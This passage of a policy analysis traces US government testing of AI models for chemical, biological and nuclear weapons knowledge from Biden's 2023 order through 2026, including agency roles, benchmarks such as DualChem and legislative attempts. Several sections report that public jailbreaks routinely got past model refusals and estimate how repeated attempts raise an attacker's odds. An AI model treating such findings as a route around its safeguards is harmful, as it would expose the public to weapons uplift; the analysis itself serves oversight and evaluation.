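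These results provide little information about weapons. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI state that the biology tests covered practical research, not the model's knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, they say that AISI remained uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risks, partly because it had no data from laboratory uplift studies. They published no chemistry results for either model.

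The Claude tests produced a clearer result about guardrails. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The British institute also routinely got past the safeguards. Refusals alone were not enough to keep dangerous knowledge from a persistent user, though developers have other defenses, such as monitoring accounts.

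### Deadlines for the next administration

The day after Biden signed NSM-25, McKenzie (2024) noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office. All the weapons-testing deadlines did, since the earliest was 120 days after the signing and Trump took office after 88 days, on 20 January 2025.

| Deadline | Days after Trump took office | What was due |
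|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (day 120) | 32 | NNSA's capability for rapid testing |
| 22 April 2025 (day 180) | 92 | NNSA's first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model; AISI's tests of two models, and its guidance |
| 22 May 2025 (day 210) | 122 | The roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 21 July 2025 (day 270) | 182 | Energy's biological and chemical pilot; the first yearly reports from Energy and AISI |

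The deadlines formally stood until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25.

AISI's testing of two models is the best evidence that a task was completed, though it doesn't fully match the requirements. AISI tested o1 before its release and well before the deadline. But Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so on a strict reading AISI still needed to test a second model. It's also doubtful that multiple-choice questions about ordinary research satisfied the requirement to assess help with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters probably based the requirements partly on what AISI was already doing.

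Anthropic reports that NNSA's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude before the two began to develop safeguards, so NNSA's human testing was clearly working by about the spring of 2025. It is more doubtful that NNSA could automate its tests or run them quickly. In December 2025, about ten months after the first deadline, it was only starting the Technology Modernization Fund project that was partly meant to speed up its evaluations. NNSA may still have technically complied, since it only had to "seek to develop" the capability.

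In July 2026, two members of the House introduced a bill that would direct NNSA to establish an AI nuclear evaluation program, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). The bill might mean NNSA still lacked a proper program, but Congress also often writes existing programs into law to protect them.

There is no known public record that the agencies finished the biological and chemical roadmap, that Energy started the pilot, or that the yearly reports were sent to the President. This is only weak evidence that the agencies missed these deadlines, because the roadmap and the reports were meant for the White House and the pilot was for classified work.

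## What did the revocation of January 2025 end, and what continued?

President Trump revoked Order 14110 along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), numbered Executive Order 14148, lists it 59th, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one about sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump complained of diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but he gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

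The revocation canceled the instructions to agencies but did not settle what should happen to the work they had already done. Trump ordered two reviews of that work. Order 14148 required the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review the actions agencies had taken under all 78 revoked documents. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which ordered a separate review for AI. Three White House advisers had to review all agency actions under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

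Order 14179 let agencies keep anything that did not get in the way of the new policy, whose stated aims include national security. An NNSA official could therefore easily argue that testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge served the policy. The only two documents Trump singled out for revision were budget-office memoranda about how agencies use and buy AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) overstates the order's reach when it describes it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models.

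There is no known public list of what the review found. The reviewers may have examined the weapons testing and decided to keep it, or they may never have examined it.

### Which work depended on the order

Revoking an order ends only what depends on that order. For example, Order 14110 had amended an older order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump reported that he had revoked Order 14110 and that the emergency "remains in effect", since the older order was still in force.

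The same reasoning applies to the weapons assignments. Homeland Security's finished report on CBRN threats remained advice after the revocation.

Unfinished tasks were more likely to be dropped, because the revocation ended the duty to finish them. The clearest example is section 4.7, which required agencies to review whether releasing their own data could help someone develop CBRN weapons. The review was due two days after the revocation, so an agency that had not finished it could stop.

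The administration announced in July 2024 that the Department of Energy had completed its task on tools and testbeds. But tests for AI models need constant updating, and after January 2025 the order no longer required the department to update them.

The Los Alamos study with OpenAI continued after the revocation because it did not depend on the order for money or legal authority. The order had given a reason for the study, but the program had its own budget.

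A signed agreement also survives a revocation, because it binds the parties on its own terms. The Defense Department had a contract with the National Academies, which published their study about two months after the revocation. The department could probably have canceled the contract, as federal contracts usually allow, but that would have taken a separate decision. The revocation also did not automatically end the testing agreements that AISI signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, or NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic, under which the pilot tests of Claude ran into February 2025. However, either side can leave a voluntary agreement.

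| Assignment | State on 20 January 2025 | What the revocation removed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: company reports | Rule proposed, apparently not final | The instruction to collect reports | No known final rule |
| Defense: National Academies study | Under contract, not yet published | Nothing that affected the contract | Published in March 2025 |
| Homeland Security: CBRN report | Finished and public | Nothing; the order required only one report | Congress broke up the office that wrote it in 2026 |
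| Energy: tools and testbeds | Announced as complete; tests under way | The order's duty, though NSM-25 still required nuclear tests | NNSA went on testing and asked for more money |
| NIST: guidelines and benchmarks | Draft on managing misuse published | The duty to produce them | Commerce's center kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among its subjects |

### The company reporting rule

Section 4.2(a), on company reports, was the only one of the five assignments that could compel developers to act, and the revocation weakened it the most. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge, had proposed a rule to require the reports regularly. A proposed rule invites comment but does not bind companies. When Trump revoked the order, he withdrew the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out.

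Commerce could still have tried to finish the rule. The Defense Production Act, which authorized it, had not changed, and BIS had justified its questions mostly by the needs of military suppliers, which are the Act's subject. But keeping the reports would have meant going against a direct instruction from Trump. A duty on AI developers was the most obvious candidate for removal under Order 14179, and he had told agencies that could not undo such an action immediately to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime.

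It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, though this makes no practical difference to companies, since an unfinished rule binds nobody.

The government lost its legal claim to see the results when a developer tested its own model for help with biological weapons. That claim was narrow, but a company that found something alarming would have had to report it. After the revocation, this federal program no longer required that report. A future President could restore the requirement without asking Congress, provided that the Defense Production Act is still in force.

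### Why NSM-25 survived

NSM-25, the October 2024 memorandum that divided the testing among agencies, was not revoked with the order. According to the opening lines of the version the White House published, it fulfills section 4.8 of Order 14110, but Biden had issued it as a separate directive. It was not on the list of 78, which included several presidential memoranda as well as executive orders.

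Trump dealt with national security memoranda separately. Order 14148 gave the National Security Advisor 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to review all of Biden's and recommend which to rescind. NSM-25 arguably also came under the AI review, since Biden had issued it to carry out a section of Order 14110. It formally stayed in force after both reviews and lasted 501 days under Trump, after 88 under Biden.

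NNSA therefore still had a presidential instruction to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Commerce's center still had one to pursue voluntary tests before models were released. The agencies may not have fully followed these instructions. The yearly reports were due to the President, so the White House could choose not to ask for them.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Order 14179 also required the President's advisers to write an action plan for AI within 180 days. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House unveiled the plan on 23 July 2025 in response to that order. Much of the plan is about removing obstacles for AI companies, but one section calls for the federal government to take a leading part in assessing the dangers frontier models pose to national security.

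The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and explosives as possible risks of the most powerful AI systems. It recommends that Commerce's center lead the evaluation of frontier models in partnership with their developers, and that it work with agencies that have expertise in these weapons. NSM-25 had given the same office a similar assignment under its former name. A separate section on biosecurity recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, the subject of the White House's November 2026 policy.

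The same order led to both a review that could have ended the testing and a plan that recommended more of it. The most likely explanation is that Trump's advisers objected to rules for companies and to the parts of Executive Order 14110 unrelated to weapons, but not to the government finding out what models can do.

Supporters of testing were pleased with the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the section on federal evaluations first but warned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. The R Street Institute, in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, also welcomed the idea of working closely with developers on emerging threats. Bullock's warning was sound, because agencies don't have to carry out a recommendation in a plan, and this one had none of the deadlines or reporting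 duties of NSM-25. The two documents coexisted for about ten months, and only Biden's NSM-25 was binding.

### The end of the CWMD office

The Homeland Security office that wrote the CBRN report closed about fifteen months after the order was revoked. The closure seems to have had little to do with AI. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that Congress had needed to reauthorize the office in 2023, that Senator Rand Paul had held this up, and that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting group, was close to shutting it. The administration then proposed eliminating the office in its fiscal year 2026 budget request.

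Congress agreed to break up CWMD and spread its functions across Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). It did so in the appropriations act for that year, which became law for most of the department on 30 April 2026. The office had 223 staff in September 2024, 200 a year later and 137 by the end of March 2026, so it had lost almost two-fifths of them before the act passed.

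The money mostly survived. CWMD's budget for 2025 was $409 million, and the amounts that Congress transferred add up to roughly $370 million:

- About $217 million went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), chiefly for training, support staff, and programs that help cities and states detect attacks.
- The department's science directorate received $54 million for research and its support.
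- Most of the remaining equipment money, about $40 million, went to Customs and Border Protection for large radiation detectors.
- The Office of the Secretary received $57 million for CBRN risk work, detection planning and a center that monitors disease outbreaks.

None of these lines mentions AI. The people who worked on AI and weapons most plausibly belong with the risk work in the Office of the Secretary, but the budget figures cannot confirm that. They might have to move again, because the administration's 2027 budget request would put CWMD's policy, risk and threat-analysis staff in a new office at the department's cybersecurity agency. That request may be out of date, since it was made on 3 April 2026, before Congress had settled the arrangements for 2026.

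Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, notes that an assistant secretary used to run the office, as the U.S. Code required, and that a civil-service coordinator would now oversee what is left of the effort. Coyle expects this change to reduce the effort's influence considerably, but considers some of the transfers sensible, such as moving the radiation detectors to the border agency. The loss of rank probably matters more for AI than for detectors, because CWMD's 2024 recommendations were voluntary and depended on someone senior persuading other agencies and companies to adopt them.

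### What NSPM-11 replaced, and what it left out

Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until 5 June 2026. NSPM-11, as published by the White House, "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance".

The scope of "associated guidance" is unclear. It most naturally covers the framework on the government's own use of AI that accompanied NSM-25. It might also cover guidance that Commerce's center had written for developers because NSM-25 required it, such as advice on measuring whether a model could help with biological weapons. But the center would lose little under this wider reading, because it could publish the same advice again under its own powers.

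By June 2026, the dated tasks in NSM-25's section on testing were all done or overdue. The last, guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, had been due on 17 April. The rescission ended the continuing duties: yearly reports to the President, the sharing of test results between agencies within 30 days, and Homeland Security's advice on biological and chemical tests. The second round of yearly reports would have been due on 21 July, about six weeks after the rescission.

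NSPM-11 is mainly about giving soldiers and intelligence officers AI faster. Its public text does not contain the words "chemical", "biological", "radiological" or "nuclear". Trump addressed it to the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security, among others, but not to the Secretaries of Commerce or Health and Human Services, who had both received NSM-25. Four of its provisions could still be relevant to testing models for weapons knowledge.

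The first is an "AI test range for national security use cases". White House officials had until 3 September to include it in a plan for secure computing facilities, and it depends on funding from Congress. "Use cases" suggests that the range is for trying out AI the government wants to use, although a range with secure computers could also host tests of what information about weapons a model can provide.

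Another provision requires the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy and the heads of intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October. These partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises. Their stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and from distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, so the exercises are more likely to involve breaking into a company's systems than testing what its model knows about nerve agents.

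The memorandum also sets a 3 October deadline for standard methods of testing AI used in national security. A classified annex is due within 90 days, but its contents are unknown.

NSPM-11 could also affect which companies' models NNSA tests. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for instance by keeping the ability to switch off or alter a system that the military depends on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both connect this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, NNSA's best-known testing partner. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The Department of Energy could therefore keep a contract to test a company's model after ending its other contracts with that company, but the Secretary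 would have to report the exception to the White House personally and, presumably, renew it every year.

### Did the mandate lapse or move?

On one reading, the President's instruction to test models for CBRN risks ended in June 2026. NSM-25 had set out those tests publicly and in detail, with named agencies and dates. NSPM-11, which replaced it, has nothing similar, and in its preamble Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The tests it does require assess whether a system is reliable and secure enough for the government to use, so a model could pass all of them and still give a user good advice on making a pathogen more dangerous.

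The other reading is that the mandate moved elsewhere. NSPM-11 preserves "the authority granted by law" to each department, and neither NNSA nor Commerce's center needs a memorandum to test a model with its developer's consent. Commerce gave the center its duties in June 2025, and the Action Plan endorsed them a month later. NNSA's 2027 budget request, written before NSPM-11, describes AI assessment as part of its ordinary work on nuclear threats. The rest of the mandate could be in NSPM-11's classified annex. There is a precedent for this, since NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI.

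Outside experts do not settle what ended and what continued, and neither of the two cited here discusses tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons knowledge. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that Biden routed the testing of frontier models through NIST and that Trump "brings testing in-house". This is true of systems the government buys, but Nguyen leaves out that NSM-25 had already given the nuclear tests to NNSA. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies, chiefly in the principle that human commanders remain responsible for what AI does.

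Klare sees a turn towards caution in NSPM-11 and in the executive order Trump signed three days earlier. But the caution in NSPM-11 is mostly about faulty products and unreliable suppliers, and the voluntary framework in the other order is for assessing cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

Whether the testing moved or lapsed probably depends on the weapon and on whether the tests are classified. Nuclear and radiological testing is better described as having moved, because NNSA has the staff, the classified information and its own budget line. The same seems true of unclassified biological and chemical testing, since Commerce's center still lists both subjects among its duties. Classified biological and chemical testing is better described as having lapsed. NSM-25 required only a roadmap and a pilot project for it,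 there is no public sign that either exists, and no other public document assigns the work to anyone. An annex could prove this wrong, but few people have read it, so it is weak support for any particular claim about its contents.

Even where the work continued, it became easier to stop. An agency that drops a test required by the President fails in a duty, at least on paper, and the omission should appear in its yearly report. If it drops a voluntary test, it may not have to tell anyone.

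### Attempts to put the testing into law

An act of Congress would have protected the work from both rescissions. Members of Congress have proposed at least four relevant bills since 2024, and as of early December 2026 none is known to have become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (Senate, 2024) | Give Energy's AI programs a basis in statute; its findings cite section 4.1(b) of the order | Expired when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
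| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy evaluation program | Introduced; no known committee vote |
| Bill on Commerce's center (House, 2026) | Establish the center in statute | The House science committee advanced it in June 2026; no known vote by the full House |
| Bill on NNSA (House, 2026) | Direct NNSA to set up an AI nuclear evaluation program | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to committee; no known vote |

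The 2024 bill came closest to building on the order, but it expired 17 days before Trump revoked section 4.1(b). Had it passed, its reference to that section would have become outdated with no legal effect, because a bill's findings explain its purpose and impose no requirements. The programs it established would have remained until Congress repealed them.

The two Senate bills would fix different weaknesses. One would have put Energy's programs into statute, which would have made them last but would not by itself have given Energy a right to any company's model. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill addresses that problem, but it would require far more of companies than the order did, which may be why it appears to have made less progress than the House bill on Commerce's center.

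The three later bills will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They would then have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Establishing an office in law also doesn't guarantee its survival. Coyle points out that the U.S. Code had provided for the CWMD office and an assistant secretary to lead it. But Congress removed the office's staff and funding through a spending act, and Coyle was still urging lawmakers to rewrite that section of the Code weeks after the office had ceased to exist.

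## Who tests AI models for these weapons risks at the end of 2026?

No single agency tests AI models for all CBRN risks. The Commerce Department's center leads on biology and chemistry, and NNSA leads on nuclear and radiological weapons. An order Trump signed in June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a newer assignment, but it concerns hacking.

| Body | What it covers | What it relies on |
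|---|---|---|
| Commerce's center (CAISSI) | Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, mainly in unclassified tests | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Energy, through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological knowledge, including in classified tests | A developer's consent, or weights that anyone can download |
| NSA | Cyber capabilities, in a classified benchmark | Executive Order 14409, with voluntary access to models |
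| White House task force | No known tests of its own; it coordinates policy and has commissioned a report on risks | Trump's instructions |
| Developers and private testers | Whatever they choose, including weapons knowledge | Their own models, or public access to other companies' models |

No agency has a public assignment to run classified tests for biological or chemical weapons.

### The center's agreements with developers

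The center can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do so in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the center, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the renegotiated agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

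Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The tone had changed and three more large developers had signed agreements, but in June 2025 Lutnick had already told the center to make such agreements, and the Action Plan had endorsed its evaluations a month later. Meta and Amazon, which also build large models, were not among the five developers with agreements.

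By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, much faster than NNSA's ten-month pilot with Anthropic, but an evaluation could range from an afternoon with a question set to weeks of red-teaming. The total also covers every subject the center works on, including hacking and the abilities of foreign models. NIST did not break it down, so it is unclear how many evaluations dealt with biology or chemistry.

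Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which helps with weapons testing. If the ordinary version of a model scores 20% on a set of chemistry questions, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. If the version without safeguards scores 60%, they know that the safeguards block many correct answers, and roughly how much someone could gain by getting around them. They still need to test the ordinary version to find out how hard that would be.

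The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. This does not by itself fill the gap in classified biological and chemical testing, because permission to run classified tests does not assign anyone to test a particular subject. NIST's announcement does not list the subjects, and NIST still gives the center the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

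### A vacant post and a line to the White House

The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The next director, Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce official described the appointment as interim from the start. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

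The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. NNSA's single modernization project, only part of which is for AI, will cost almost three times as much.

It has also become less clear who the center reports to. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

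Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the new arrangement could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

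The center was already subject to politics, since Lutnick, a cabinet member, sets its directives. The change leaves fewer people between a test result and the President's advisers. That would help if a test found something urgent about a model due for release the following week, but it would be harmful if a result were merely inconvenient, because an informal request to change it may leave no record. There is no known case of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one because the center has stopped publishing its reports.

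### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, the memorandum that rescinded Biden's testing instructions. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies maintain a classified benchmark, and the director of NSA decides whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model".
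2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Suppose a company finishes a model in August and NSA decides it is covered. The company gives the government access on 1 September and can release the model to, say, a few power companies and banks by 1 October. The order sets no minimum period for government access before these partners get the model, and no waiting period between their access and the public release. It also disclaims any intention to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, so the company could skip the process.

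The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

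The order's benchmark must assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and the threshold comes from the same process. The words "chemical", "biological", "radiological" and "nuclear" do not appear in the order. In setting the threshold, NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the War Department. The Secretary of Commerce has a consulting role in the wider process, through NIST. The order does not name the Secretary of Energy for a consulting role, although it allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

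Officials have described the finished tests in the same way. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the tests would measure hacking capabilities. The administration has withheld the framework, so it could be broader than the order.

### What a cyber threshold misses

For general-purpose models, a test of hacking may be an acceptable substitute for a test of weapons knowledge. A model that writes excellent code has usually had a great deal of training, which also tends to make it better at chemistry. Such a model would probably cross NSA's threshold, and the government would have it for up to 30 days. The order does not limit the agencies to cyber tests in that time, so Commerce's center or NNSA could question the model about pathogens or plutonium if the developer's terms of use allowed this and the agency holding the model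 shared it.

Thirty days is enough time for a question set and some red-teaming, but not for most uplift studies, which the Los Alamos researchers thought could take weeks to months.

A cyber benchmark cannot measure the weapons risk of specialized biological models. The genome language models that designed working phages cannot break into a computer, so the benchmark would score them at or near zero however good they became at designing viruses. They would therefore never become covered frontier models, and the framework would not give the government early access to them. The 2023 order tried to cover such models with a separate, lower threshold for training on biological sequence data, but the 2026 order has no equivalent.

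Biological, chemical and nuclear testing therefore still depends on the center's agreements and on NNSA's own program.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the nearest thing to an extension of the order. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

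The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study covers three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "biosecurity and dual-use applications", and the control and accountability of models.

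The White House is therefore considering biology again, though only as a subject for study. Chemistry could come under "dual-use applications", but nuclear weapons do not clearly fit anything on the list. The panel will revisit a question that Homeland Security and the National Academies both examined under the 2023 order. Another study is justified because models have improved greatly since then and the Homeland Security office that wrote the first report no longer exists. But studying the risk is not the same as testing models for it, and the task force has not announced any change to NSA's benchmark.

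The task force is also building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is in charge of it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system would presumably cover a jailbreak that got weapons advice out of a released model. This could restore part of what the government lost in January 2025, when developers' prospective duty to report their red-team results ended.

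It is unclear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

### DualChem, a public test of chemistry

The most detailed public result connected with the center's weapons work came from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. On 28 October 2026 it announced DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale developed it under a research agreement signed with the center in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. The choice is notable because the Department of Energy has no named chemical evaluation on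 the public record.

According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions for the test about designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the product and managing information. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise then checked them. Many earlier safety tests used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize by their wording. The DualChem questions could come from a graduate student or from someone planning harm, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

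Scale ran more than 30 models on the test. It also compared people who had bachelor's degrees in chemistry with and without help from a model.

| Who answered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 50% |
| Best models | 67% |
| People with a chemistry degree, without a model | 32% |
| People with a chemistry degree, with a model | 48% |

With 600 questions, chance would move a model's score by only about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the gap between average and top models. The best models still get about a third of the questions wrong, so the test can measure improvement in later models.

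The 16-point gain for people is harder to interpret because Sehwag's summary does not give the number of participants or specify whether those without a model could search the internet. If they could not, a search engine might have supplied some of the same gain. A biology study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, made a more useful comparison. Novices with a model did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts, but all the tasks were computer-based.

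People who used a model also scored about the same as the average model did alone. They may have just copied the model's answers. If so, their scores will rise as models improve, whether or not they understand more chemistry.

### What 67% means for danger

A score of 67% shows that the best models have a lot of practical chemical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but not that their help would be enough to succeed. The questions cover ordinary techniques, and a correct answer about purification helps far more students than attackers. A written test also doesn't measure hands-on skill.

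An average score also doesn't show which answers were right. Two models could both score 67%, with one failing on the steps where untrained people usually get stuck and the other getting those steps right but making mistakes in routine record-keeping. The second would be more dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability test should establish what a model adds to what an attacker already has, and which bottleneck it removes. DualChem gives a partial answer to the first question for people with a chemistry degree, but its published averages don't show which bottleneck a model removes.

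Research on biology tests supports this. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) statistically estimated how well each task separates weaker models from stronger ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. If chemistry is similar, officials would learn more from a list of the questions that models have just begun to answer than from a rise in the average score.

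DualChem's results on guardrails are more worrying than its accuracy scores. Models often flagged a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer. Answering is not wrong in itself, since most people who ask such questions have good reasons. But Sehwag told FedScoop she would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, a pattern the researchers did not find.

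Making models refuse every question they flag would not fix this, because their severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. Such a rule would block many harmless questions and let some harmful ones through. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough, as AISI's jailbreak tests had suggested in 2024. Scale has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

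Another company, Gray Swan, regularly publishes results on how well safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A low figure can understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. In practice, a developer might notice and close the account first.

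### Who should do the testing?

Because of the rules on Restricted Data, there is little dispute that NNSA should test AI models for nuclear weapons risk. The main dispute is over who should test for biological and chemical weapons risk, and who should set and check the thresholds.

Commerce's center has the strongest practical claim to the role. It already has agreements with five developers and has done dozens of evaluations. Because its work is mostly unclassified, it can also use outside chemists and biologists, as it did for DualChem. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a capable tester, but it also has reason to prefer one that has no power to compel it. The objections to the center are its small budget, its vacant director's post and doubts about its independence. More money and a permanent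 director would resolve the first two, and the House bill to establish the center in statute might help with its independence.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would instead put a compulsory program in the Department of Energy. Its laboratories have secure computers, cleared staff and specialists in several of the relevant sciences, so the department could follow up a finding from an unclassified test with a classified one without handing the work to another agency. The drawback, which NSM-25 warned of, is that secret biological or chemical work at nuclear weapons laboratories could look like offensive weapons work. The department also promotes AI through its Genesis Mission, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

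NSA has authority over cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, and its knowledge of real attacks suits it to them. Extending its role to CBRN weapons would be simple in principle, because developers would deal with one framework and one threshold process. But NSA would have to borrow people who could judge an answer about nerve agents or viruses, most likely from agencies already in the TRAINS taskforce.

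In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to NSA's role even in cyber testing. Liu argues that an agency should not both set a standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security center, as assessors. These centers work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, already have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers both manageable.

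The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but much less independent of the government. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the centers that check NSA's work. Liu wrote about cyber tests, and the centers she names are best known for computing and defense research, so tests in biology and chemistry would need other centers. Los Alamos and Livermore are also federally funded centers, so the independent assessor for weapons knowledge could be one of the Energy Department's own laboratories.

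Of these proposals, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would require a developer to hand over a model. Under the others, the tester would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

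## What was kept from the public, and was the secrecy justified?

The order and NSM-25 required plans, tests and reports, and the public has seen only a few of them. In the table, "withheld" means the work exists but the government has not released it, whether or not anyone has asked for it. "Unfinished" means agencies apparently dropped the work. "No public record" means outsiders cannot tell whether the work exists.

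| Required product | Does it exist? | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy's plan for tools and testbeds (due July 2024) | Almost certainly | Withheld | The White House announced that Energy had completed the task, but no text has appeared |
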